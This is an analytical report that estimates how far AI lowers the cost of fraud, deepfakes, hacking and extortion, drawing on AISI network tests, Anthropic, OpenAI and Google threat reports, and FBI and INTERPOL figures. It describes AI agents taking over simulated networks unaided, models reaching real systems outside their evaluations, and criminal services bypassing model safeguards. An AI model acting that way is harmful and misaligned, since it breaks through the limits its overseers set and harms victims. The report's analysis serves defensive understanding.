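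Fact-checkers and researchers in other elections also found more simple fakes than AI ones:

- During India's 2024 election, a researcher who studies WhatsApp there guessed that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated, according to BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*.
- Before the Philippine midterms of 2025, AI fakes were becoming more common and more deceptive, but simpler manipulations still dominated what fact-checkers flagged, as Vera Files' *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* reports.
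- Researchers used dummy social media accounts to collect visual misinformation during the 2024 elections in Belgium, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. In LSE's *Seeing is believing* (2025), they write that their results could offer "some reassurance" to people who had feared a flood of deepfakes.

Most of this evidence comes from 2024, when generated video was worse and cost more, so the share of fakes made with AI has probably grown since. The number of fakes is also a poor measure of their effect, because one widely shared video can matter more than a thousand that almost nobody watches.

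AI has a clearer advantage when the propagandist needs a particular politician to say a particular thing. There may be no old footage to reuse, and a lookalike may not fool anyone. But a realistic video doesn't guarantee that people will believe the event it shows. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments in which 89% of people correctly classified a deepfake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation, the highest rate for any clip. The more controversial an invented event seemed, the less people believed it. The clips were made with an older generation of the technology, but better video wouldn't make an absurd announcement more plausible.

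Many political deepfakes aren't meant to deceive. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive ones were only a fraction of those in circulation, even during election periods. Counting all political deepfakes would therefore overstate how much AI helps propagandists.

### Live face-swapping

Face-swapping software replaces the face of someone on a video call as they speak and move. For 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, a reporter used a gaming laptop to test a program popular with scammers. On a Microsoft Teams call, another man appeared with the reporter's face. He could pinch his cheek and cover his nose without disrupting the face swap.

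Scammers still need a person to do the talking on video calls. Scam compounds hire people they call "AI models" to charm victims on video while software adjusts their faces to match the invented profile. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* reports that one applicant asked for $7,000 a month. Frank on Fraud's *The AI Model That Scammed My Mom Wants A New Job* describes a fraud specialist who saw a job advert and recognised the woman in it, who had earlier been used in an attempt to scam his mother. She wanted $5,000 to $6,000 a month. Both figures are asking prices, one from a security company's blog and one from a personal blog, and may be far from what compounds usually pay. The dating-app studio also kept human workers for its video calls.

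The software does save the cost of hiring a different person for each face. Malwarebytes reports recruitment adverts for jobs with about 100 calls a day. The table is based on the assumptions that a compound has five invented women who each need 20 calls a day, that a performer costs $6,000 a month for 26 working days, and that the software costs $1,000 to $10,000 a month.

| Arrangement | Monthly cost | Cost per call |
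|---|---|---|
| Five performers, one for each profile | $30,000 | $11.54 |
| One performer with face-swapping | $7,000 to $16,000 | $2.69 to $6.15 |

If both arrangements work equally well, the uplift per dollar is about 2 to 4. This is much less than for long text conversations with a cheap model, because the compound still has to pay the performer. The uplift would be even smaller if the compound could use one performer's real face for all five profiles, which works as long as the victims don't know each other.

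This comparison doesn't apply when the attacker impersonates someone the victim knows, as in the Singapore fraud. The baseline is then a different kind of fraud, such as an email that asks for a payment.

### The Arup fraud

The most famous deepfake fraud took about US$25 million from Arup, a British engineering and design firm. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. According to the South China Morning Post, the message said he had to carry out a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside and joined a video conference.

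The employee was the only real person on the call. Police said the scammers used deepfake technology to imitate the other participants, working from video and audio found on YouTube. According to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024), the videos were pre-recorded and did not interact with him. The scammers therefore didn't need to swap faces live, as long as the meeting was one where a junior employee would expect to listen while his superiors talked.

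Over about a week, he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, Dezeen reports. Police received a report on 29 January, after the money had gone, according to the University of Hong Kong (2024). That May, Arup publicly confirmed it was the victim.

Besides the video, the scammers needed an employee who could move that much money, a message that got him onto the call, five accounts to receive the transfers, and a way to get the money out before anyone noticed. The demand for secrecy probably helped too, since it gave the employee a reason not to ask a colleague. Nobody knows whether he would have paid after a phone call or a few more emails, so the loss cannot be attributed to the video alone.

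If the scammers needed ten minutes of footage, it would have cost $200,000 at the top of Kaspersky's older price range, or less than 1% of what they took. At $0.10 a second, generating ten minutes costs $60. That saving makes little difference to scammers who expect to steal this much, but it could make attempts on much smaller companies worthwhile.

One large theft also doesn't show the average return. If each attempt costs $50,000, including research and accounts, and one in 1,000 brings in $25.6 million, the scammers spend $50 million for each success and lose money. They would need about one success in 512 attempts to break even. Averaging Arup with the Singapore fraud would still leave out failed attempts, because both made the news after an employee had paid. Police also recovered the money in Singapore. To calculate the return, investigators would need to know how many attempts failed,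 for example because a finance worker joined a similar call and then phoned the real boss.

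## How much do AI agents save in hacking and extortion?

In the Arup fraud, software faked the people on the video call, and human scammers did the rest. An AI agent can take over much more of the work. Given a goal, it runs a command, reads the result, decides what to try next and repeats this for hours. An agent that breaks into a network and copies its files replaces a skilled technician, including the time spent reading manuals and fixing mistakes. Such technicians earn far more than the scam-compound typists a text generator replaces when it drafts phishing emails, so an agent can save more dollars per job if it finishes the job.

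### Why reliability matters more than price

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and has to give up after any failure. It would complete the takeover in only 19% of its attempts. If it could notice a failure and retry that step once, it would succeed in 92% of attempts, and the retries would add only about 5% to the work of a full run. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an agent that fails once may fail again for the same reason, but this arithmetic helps explain how a modest improvement can raise an agent's success rate from low to nearly perfect.

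The price of a run means little without its success rate. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI spent about $85 on a 100-million-token test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.5 for roughly half the price. DeepSeek's lower price saves an attacker money only if the run produces something useful.

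### A $168 break-in

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this network has stronger security than The Last Ones and that its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its attempts that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful attempt at about $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

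All 12 attempts succeeded, so the cost per success was the same as the cost per attempt. Twelve is a small sample, but a larger one probably wouldn't change the figure much. If the model's true success rate were 78%, it would succeed in all 12 attempts about once in 20 such experiments, and each success would still cost only about $215.

The test conditions matter more. AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so an ordinary customer can't buy this performance for $168. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. A criminal would have to gain or buy that foothold, and the $168 doesn't include this.

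Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems or real users, so it offered fewer ways to break in. AISI describes the results as a lower bound.

#### The price of a human expert

Rodriguez and colleagues assumed a $500,000 salary for a Google specialist, or $2,000 per working day, so $168 buys about 40 minutes of the specialist's time. AISI spent five months building the network, not attacking it, although some news coverage contrasted those five months of human work with the model's five hours. The table shows the wages for an attack that would take a person a day, a week or four weeks, at the $500,000 salary and at a tenth of it.

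| Time a person needs (assumed) | Wages at $500,000 a year | Wages at $50,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| One day | $2,000 (12 times $168) | $200 (1.2 times) |
| One week | $10,000 (60 times) | $1,000 (6 times) |
| Four weeks | $40,000 (238 times) | $4,000 (24 times) |

Digital Today reports that in a smaller AISI test, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task, which required working out what a program does without its original code. AISI estimated that an expert could need about 12 hours, which would cost $3,000 at Google's salary or $300 at a tenth of it.

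The two prices cover different things. A company that hires human testers also pays for care not to break anything, a written report and advice on repairs, none of which an attacker needs. The $168 covers only computation. It leaves out the labor of setting up the agent and choosing the victim, and the cost of getting a model without its safeguards.

An attacker's cheapest alternative to an AI agent may be a fairly unskilled person rather than an expert. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside their tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of these models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. A fairly unskilled person could have done the same, so against badly protected targets the agent mainly saves the cost of cheap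 labour.

The models still often fail against well-protected software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones. These percentages cover many different challenges, so an attacker who fails at a hard target won't necessarily get in after two or three more tries. He may pay for each attempt and fail every time.

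### Two campaigns that used agents

Anthropic's investigators have seen criminals and spies use agents against real victims, who do have security teams. Two of their cases show different kinds of savings. The company identifies each group by a number.

#### Spies who automated their repairs

GTG-20006 is an espionage group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Its targets included Ukrainian and European governments and makers of military drones.

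Security products catch many hacking tools by recognising them. The group behind a detected tool normally has to stop using it and build a new version, which takes time and skilled labour. GTG-20006 had agents monitor whether security products detected its tools and rework any that were detected. The people running the operation mostly stepped in to adjust the agents' instructions.

Replacing tools faster is valuable even to a state that can easily afford programmers. Suppose, as an invented example, that defenders recognise each new tool after a week. If people need two weeks to replace it, the group has a working tool a third of the time. If agents replace it in a day, the group has one 88% of the time, which is about 2.6 times as much regardless of what programmers earn.

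Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans and operations. The group took email from at least eight organisations through one of its systems and used AI to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In a separate break-in at a North African government authority, it took more than 300,000 national identity records. Anthropic doesn't say how many people worked on the campaign, how often the agents rebuilt a tool or how long rebuilding took. It says attackers can now outpace this kind of detection "at least in theory". Defenders can also look for suspicious behaviour, which a rebuilt tool doesn't automatically hide.

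#### Extortionists in a hurry

GTG-50014 is a cluster of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. The cluster includes the intruder mentioned earlier, who went from one stolen credential to control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, an affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

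One French-speaking operator used ten rented servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for login details that developers had left inside. Searching by hand would take 30,000 hours at just one minute per app, and cost $150,000 at $5 an hour. AI saved him far less than that, because nobody would have hired people for this work. Ordinary software can scan files for passwords, and his system included a standard scanner.

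Speed can be worth more to an intruder than the saved wages, because it leaves defenders less time to react. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour. An intruder who needs 30 hours has a 4% chance of finishing unnoticed, while one who needs three hours has a 73% chance. Working ten times faster would make the theft about 17 times as likely to succeed. The advantage shrinks if working faster makes the intruder easier to notice. Zero Energy can't show how noticeable agents are, because nobody was watching for intruders there.

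The affiliates also stole keys to AI services from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, at the key owner's expense. They gave up the money they could have made by selling the key, but a model's official price is still a poor guide to what these attackers spend.

#### What the cases leave out

Anthropic doesn't report the wages, computing bills or ransom payments needed to calculate uplift per dollar for either campaign. It gives only a few isolated sums. One GTG-50014 attacker claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies he was also extorting. Another group, GTG-50020, stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, though this doesn't show that anyone paid.

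GTG-50020 also shows that many attempts can achieve little. It attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, none of which worked. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones, so the speeds it describes are probably above average.

### Small victims and tailored blackmail

An extortionist who expects $1.5 million from a victim hardly cares whether the break-in costs $168 or $10,000, but for smaller victims the difference can decide whether an attack happens. Suppose one small business in ten pays a ransom of $5,000, so the attacker earns $500 per attempt on average. If each attempt takes a week of work from someone paid $50,000 a year, the labor costs about $1,000 and the attacker loses about $500. If an agent can do the work for $168, the attacker makes $332, before paying for the foothold and for collecting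 the money.

Carlini and colleagues used their equation for the value of an attack to make the same point about the "long tail" of little-used software. They didn't expect the models of the time to help well-funded attackers much, because human experts were still better at finding and exploiting flaws. Zero Energy has made that part of their argument out of date. Their point about little-used software doesn't depend on expert-level models, and it gets stronger as expert work gets cheaper.

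They also argued that a model could tailor the extortion to each victim. Someone who has backups, or keeps nothing important on the machine, has little reason to pay ordinary ransomware attackers but might pay to keep an affair or a job search secret.

#### Reading half a million emails

To test this, Carlini and colleagues used an archive of about 500,000 emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first searched it for passwords, credit card numbers and social security numbers. Conventional software found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its hits were correct. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of its hits were correct.

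The conventional search cost $1.50, while the cheapest suitable language models cost $60 to $100, so an attacker would pay 40 to 67 times as much to find twice as many passwords. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the model was still worth using if a password was worth more than $0.40 to the attacker, or a credit card number more than $4.48. They assumed that removing false hits would cost nothing. Including that cost would strengthen the case for the model, since it produced fewer false hits.

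They then had a model look for secrets that can only be found by understanding the messages. Without human help, it found an executive who was having an affair with another employee. Conventional software can't do this, so the alternative is a person. At ten seconds per email, reading the archive would take almost 1,400 hours and cost about $6,900 at $5 an hour.

| Way of searching | Whole archive | Per employee |
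|---|---|---|
| Conventional software (passwords and numbers only) | $1.50 | $0.01 |
| Language model | $60 to $100 | $0.40 to $0.67 |
| Human reader (estimated) | $6,900 | $46 |

The same model is therefore expensive for finding passwords but very cheap for finding blackmail material. If one victim in 1,000 would pay $1,000 to keep a secret, reading a mailbox earns $1 on average. That covers the cost of the model but is far less than a human reader would cost. On these figures, AI makes it worthwhile to search the mail of people who are neither rich nor important.

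The experiment covers only the search. A blackmailer must still get into the mailbox, contact the victim, make a credible threat and collect the money, and some victims will go to the police. The Enron emails have also been public for more than two decades, so the models may have been trained on some of them, or on articles about them. That could make the search look easier than it would be in a stranger's mailbox.

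#### Ransomware for 70 cents

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025), by Raz and colleagues at New York University, describes a prototype that automates most of a ransomware attack. A language model examines a computer, identifies which files matter, steals or locks data, and writes the ransom note. One complete run cost about $0.70 in computation at commercial prices.

The 70 cents is a laboratory figure for a program that starts on a machine the attacker already controls. It excludes the cost of finding a victim, breaking in, negotiating and laundering the payment. Conventional ransomware can also lock files for practically nothing, so the 70 cents pays for choosing the files and writing a note to suit the victim. Doing that by hand might take an hour, or $5 at the wage used above, so AI would save $4.30 per victim. That adds up over thousands of small victims but matters little in an attack on a large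 company.

### Are attackers exploiting more flaws?

If agents make hacking this much cheaper, attackers should be exploiting more software vulnerabilities. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

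Because the share stayed at 1.4% while the number of recorded flaws rose from fewer than 50,000 in 2025 to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws has at least doubled, from fewer than 700 to 1,400. If attackers could only handle a fixed number of flaws a year, the extra discoveries would have pushed the share down to 0.7% or lower.

The doubling doesn't prove that attackers used agents to keep up, because more known flaws also give conventional hackers more to choose from. A flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one victim or 10,000, so the number of victims may have grown faster or more slowly than the count. Recent flaws will also look safer than they are if attackers haven't exploited them yet.

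The count also misses flaws that attackers find and keep secret. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, GTG-10007, whose agents searched for flaws around the clock. One automated search found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Two of the group's operators were undergraduates, which suggests that this kind of research no longer requires a team of experienced, expensive researchers.

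British officials have seen cyberattacks increase more slowly than software flaws. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The centre attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software, which attackers combine with cheap open-weight models or access from illegal resellers.

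The centre added that these attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the agents' tools gave attackers no capability they would otherwise lack. So far, the saving seems to come mostly from doing familiar work faster and with fewer people. The centre's annual review makes a similar forecast. The UK NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but won't change what they want.

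### What the same tools save defenders

A company can also use an agent to test its own network. At $168 a run, weekly tests would cost about $8,700 a year, less than one week of a specialist's time at Google's salary. The defender has some advantages over an attacker, such as permission to access the network and the source code. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer restrictions on hacking.

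OpenAI is subsidising such work for organisations with little money for security. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes six months of model access, credits, training and technical support. The $1 billion is what OpenAI says this help is worth, not the amount recipients save. A tenth of that sum would pay for almost 600,000 runs at $168 each, so a small water utility is more likely to run out of people who can act on the results than of money for runs.

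After a flaw is found, defenders have to confirm that it is real, write a fix, check that the fix doesn't break anything and get users to install it. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program can fix 20 flaws a month, and AI raises the number of valid reports from 15 to 60. The backlog then grows by 40 a month, or by 20 if AI also doubles the speed of repairs. In either case, cheaper discovery makes the program safer only if the volunteers fix the most dangerous flaws first.

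Anthropic's own effort to use AI to find software flaws has run into this problem. In a critical review, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws on the company's public list that were marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the people responsible for the software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Large companies can move faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026).

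Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker whose agent crashes a victim's server can move on to the next victim, but a hospital whose agent crashes a server while repairing it may have to cancel operations. The hospital therefore has good reason to make a person approve each change. Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre, the official quoted in Martin's September article, warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers and that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow as a result.

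A security patch can help attackers until users install it, because it reveals the flaw in the old version. Anthropic lists racing to exploit newly patched flaws among the common tactics of opportunistic hackers. If AI shortens the time they need to develop an attack from two weeks to a day, a company that installs updates once a week would no longer be safe.

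## What do threat reports and crime figures show, and what do they miss?

In March 2026, INTERPOL announced that AI-enhanced fraud was 4.5 times more profitable than traditional fraud. This is the closest official figure to an uplift per dollar for a whole class of crime, but the data behind it measure something else.

### Where the 4.5 comes from

INTERPOL's press release (2026) gave no source for the figure. The full report, *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), calls it an estimate and cites a blog post by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. The day after that post appeared, Jacqueline Burns Koven, Chainalysis's head of cyber threat intelligence, gave the numbers to a US Senate committee. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) reports that scams with links to AI vendors took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for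 other scams.

Those figures are revenue, so they don't account for what the scams spent. Suppose an ordinary scam spends $300,000 to take in $719,000, and a gang with AI spends $1.33 million to take in $3.2 million. Both take in about $2.40 for each dollar spent, so AI has given the gang no uplift per dollar, even though its profit is about 4.5 times as large.

Chainalysis identified the AI-linked scams by their cryptocurrency payments to Chinese vendors of face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models. Burns Koven notes that many scammers buy AI through ordinary payment channels instead. A gang that pays for ChatGPT with a credit card is therefore counted in the comparison group. Workers in scam compounds already use ChatGPT daily, so that group probably contains many AI users.

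The AI-linked scams also received more payments, an average of 35.1 a day compared with 3.89, and had higher median daily revenue, $4,838 compared with $518. Dividing median revenue by average payments gives about $138 per payment for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. Mixing medians with averages makes this only a rough check, but it suggests that the AI-linked gangs collected many more payments of about the same size. Burns Koven takes the extra payments as a sign that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once, but a gang with nine times as many workers would produce the same pattern.

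### Did AI make the gangs richer?

Richer gangs may have bought AI first. Suppose 100 hypothetical large gangs take in $5 million each, 900 small ones take in $500,000 each, and AI makes no difference to anyone's income. If 60 of the large gangs and 40 of the small ones buy AI, the buyers average $3.2 million and the rest average $700,000, which is almost exactly the gap Chainalysis found.

Two other comparisons in the testimony make this explanation more likely. In dollar terms, scams that used phishing kits (ready-made fake websites and related tools) were 688 times more effective than regular scams, and those that used social media accounts bought in bulk were 238 times more effective. A phishing kit can't plausibly multiply a gang's income by 688, so it's more likely that large gangs buy such things and very small ones don't. Large gangs also make more payments of every kind, which gives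 analysts more chances to spot a payment to an AI vendor.

Hidden AI users in the comparison group, by contrast, make AI look less useful than it is. A better test would measure how each gang's income changes after its first payment to an AI vendor, and compare that with the change over the same period at gangs of similar size that had not yet paid one. Blockchain payments are dated, so Chainalysis may already have the data for this. Even then, some gangs may buy AI because they are already expanding, so their growth might not be due to AI.

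### The FBI's $893 million

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893,346,472. These made up 2.2% of the year's 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3% of its $20.877 billion in losses. The FBI did not record this category in 2023 or 2024, so it is too early to measure a trend.

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to" artificial intelligence. Its analysts review complaints where appropriate, assign a crime type and adjust the loss, but the definition doesn't require evidence that the criminal used AI. A complaint may count if the victim writes that the caller sounded like a robot. Read literally, the definition also covers a complaint from someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" scheme, even if the scammers wrote every word themselves. It leaves out a victim who chatted with a language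 model for two months without suspecting it.

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses. Total losses to investment fraud were $8.65 billion, and the FBI says the difference demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, given what scam-compound workers have told researchers, but the difference alone doesn't demonstrate it, because the figures would look the same if most investment scammers used no AI.

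The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the overall average of $20,699. Most of this gap seems to exist because investment fraud, which causes large losses, is unusually common among AI-related complaints. The table compares complaints of the same type, using averages calculated from the FBI's totals.

| Crime type | AI-related share of losses | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
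|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 7.3% | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Business email compromise | 1.0% | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 2.0% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Tech support fraud | 0.9% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Employment fraud | 3.5% | $18,000 | $15,000 |
| Extortion | 2.4% | $1,700 | $1,400 |

The average AI-related loss is only about 22% larger for investment fraud, and it is smaller for romance and tech support fraud. The largest difference is in business email compromise, but only 135 of those complaints mention AI, so a few large thefts could explain it. The FBI's breakdown by crime type also leaves out about 40% of the AI-related complaints.

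The $893 million is the total lost in these cases, not the amount that AI added. Suppose scammers used AI in half of all investment fraud by value, about $4.3 billion, and it increased the takings from those frauds by 20%. AI would then have added about $720 million to losses from investment fraud alone. If AI only saved the scammers labour, it would have lowered their costs without adding to victims' losses.

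Some kinds of misuse barely appear in the figures. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, with reported losses of $0, but the FBI's ransomware figures normally leave out lost business, wages and equipment, and some victims report no loss. The FBI describes job applicants who use fake voices in online interviews, usually to get into a company's network, and the harm from that access is hard to measure in dollars. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, or fake family emergencies, but this total misses people who still believe the call was genuine and so have no reason to file a complaint.

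### 55% of cybercrime in Africa

In August 2026, INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa. That is 25 times the share of complaints that the FBI labels AI-related. African criminals may use AI more than those who target Americans, but most of the gap probably comes from how the two organisations collect data.

The FBI counts complaints that mention AI. The African figure comes from INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey of 36 member countries. OCCRP, an investigative journalism organisation, reports in *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* that the information came from police, cybersecurity units and judicial authorities, but it gives the number of countries as 26.

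INTERPOL's announcement gives the percentage without defining "enabling", which could cover both a scammer who had a chatbot correct one email and one who let an agent run the whole attack. The announcement also calls AI readiness among law enforcement agencies "alarmingly low", which raises doubts about how reliably officials can recognise AI use.

OCCRP also reports that losses rose from $192 million to $484 million, and attributes the rise mainly to AI-assisted scams and automated attacks. Africa had more than 1.1 billion mobile subscribers in 2025, and its digital economy is growing quickly, so losses would probably have risen somewhat even without AI. To separate the two effects, officials would need to compare losses from similar crimes with and without AI.

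### The 832 banned accounts

AI companies have different evidence because they can read what criminals ask their models to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

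The most common use was writing malware (560 accounts, or 67.3%). Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to another inside a network. This broadly fits the estimate by Google's experts that building malicious code takes a large share of an attack's resources. But hackers may also ask for code so often because language models are good at writing it.

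Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Because the score is a sum, someone who writes working malware but never uses it can still score highly. Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

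The rise may also partly reflect better detection, as they acknowledge. Suppose half of all abusers were medium-risk or higher throughout the year. If investigators at first caught this group half as often as low-risk abusers, the group would make up 33% of banned accounts. If investigators later caught it 25% more often than low-risk abusers, it would make up 56%, even though the abusers hadn't changed.

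Some evidence suggests that the attackers did change. Requests for help with finding user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. However, investigators may have become better at spotting the first kind of request. The 832 accounts are also only a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because they had enough detail to classify. An account used to request a single phishing email is less likely to have that much detail.

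Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This small gap suggests that AI helps beginners a lot. To measure the uplift, though, researchers would need to know how many techniques the beginners could have used with ordinary hacking software.

*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, interprets the fall in phishing as a sign that attackers have moved on to more serious work, but they may just have switched to another company's model. The commentary itself warns that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, which the most capable attackers may avoid.

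### What OpenAI and Google saw

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes less dramatic effects. It found that attackers typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models in one operation.

In one of its cases, users linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write batches of social media posts. Some posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, which makes the case close to an experiment. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the use of AI. A propagandist in that position would gain more from a popular account than from cheaper text.

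In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested the campaign went ahead without it. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on the operators' own computers. The refusal may have delayed the operators, but they had other ways to do the work.

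OpenAI also describes a Cambodian scam that used paid adverts to attract Indonesian men to a fake dating service. An AI chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist, and human scammers using ChatGPT took over later. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these figures, and criminals may exaggerate their results to impress their bosses.

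Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025. State-backed hackers used Google's Gemini models to research targets, write phishing messages and fix code. Google had not seen these hackers or any propagandists achieve breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat. Even a tenfold fall in the cost of ordinary phishing might not count as such a change.

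Google had also found a criminal tool advertised as offering autonomous agents, but no evidence that anyone was using such agents in real attacks. Yet in November 2025, Anthropic had reported a spying campaign in which Claude carried out most stages of the attacks by itself. Both companies could be right about what happened on their own systems.

Both February reports came before the models that took over the Zero Energy test network and before the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that British officials observed in the autumn. The reports are therefore better evidence of how attackers worked in 2025 than of what attackers can do now.

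### Which misuse goes uncounted?

The most detailed public reports come from companies that sell text models and agents. Companies that specialise in synthetic voices, images or video publish far less about how criminals use their products, and they may also know less. Criminals often give a text model their whole plan, and one user in the Cambodian scam gave his occupation as "scammer" when he asked ChatGPT for tax advice. A speech company may receive only a short script and a voice sample, and face-swapping software that runs on a gaming laptop may send nothing to any company.

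Victims' complaints probably have the opposite bias to company reports, because people may notice an odd voice or a flickering face but can rarely tell whether AI wrote a text message. Complaints therefore make voice and video look more important, while company reports make text and agents look more important. A count of known cases for each modality would mostly reflect who detected the misuse, not how common it was.

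Companies also tend to publish unusual cases. OpenAI describes scammers who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money that victims had lost in earlier scams. They used ChatGPT to make a fake New York bar association membership card, but they used it most often to translate messages to and from victims, which probably saved them much more labour.

No AI company can see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. If a company bans 1,000 propagandists and 900 of them switch to open-weight models, its next report may show a large fall in misuse even though the amount of propaganda has hardly changed.

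Many victims never report the crime, often because they are ashamed. INTERPOL cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimate that scams cost people $442 billion worldwide in 2025. That is 21 times the losses reported to the FBI, but under-reporting explains only part of the difference because the FBI's complaints come mainly from Americans.

### What criminals pay for AI

Criminals often pay something other than the published price for AI. They may pay nothing if they use free accounts or stolen keys, as some of the extortionists that Anthropic investigated did. They may also pay more, because AI companies ban them and they have to buy access from someone else. If a replacement account costs $20 and lasts for 500 conversations, it adds 4 cents to each one, which can be more than the computation costs.

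Sellers of criminal AI services add a markup to the cost of the underlying AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that one such service, Xanthorox, claimed to have its own AI model but relied on commercial models whose safeguards it had bypassed. Burns Koven describes marketplaces that hold a buyer's money until the seller delivers, which criminals need because they can't sue each other. Any fee those marketplaces charge also adds to the price.

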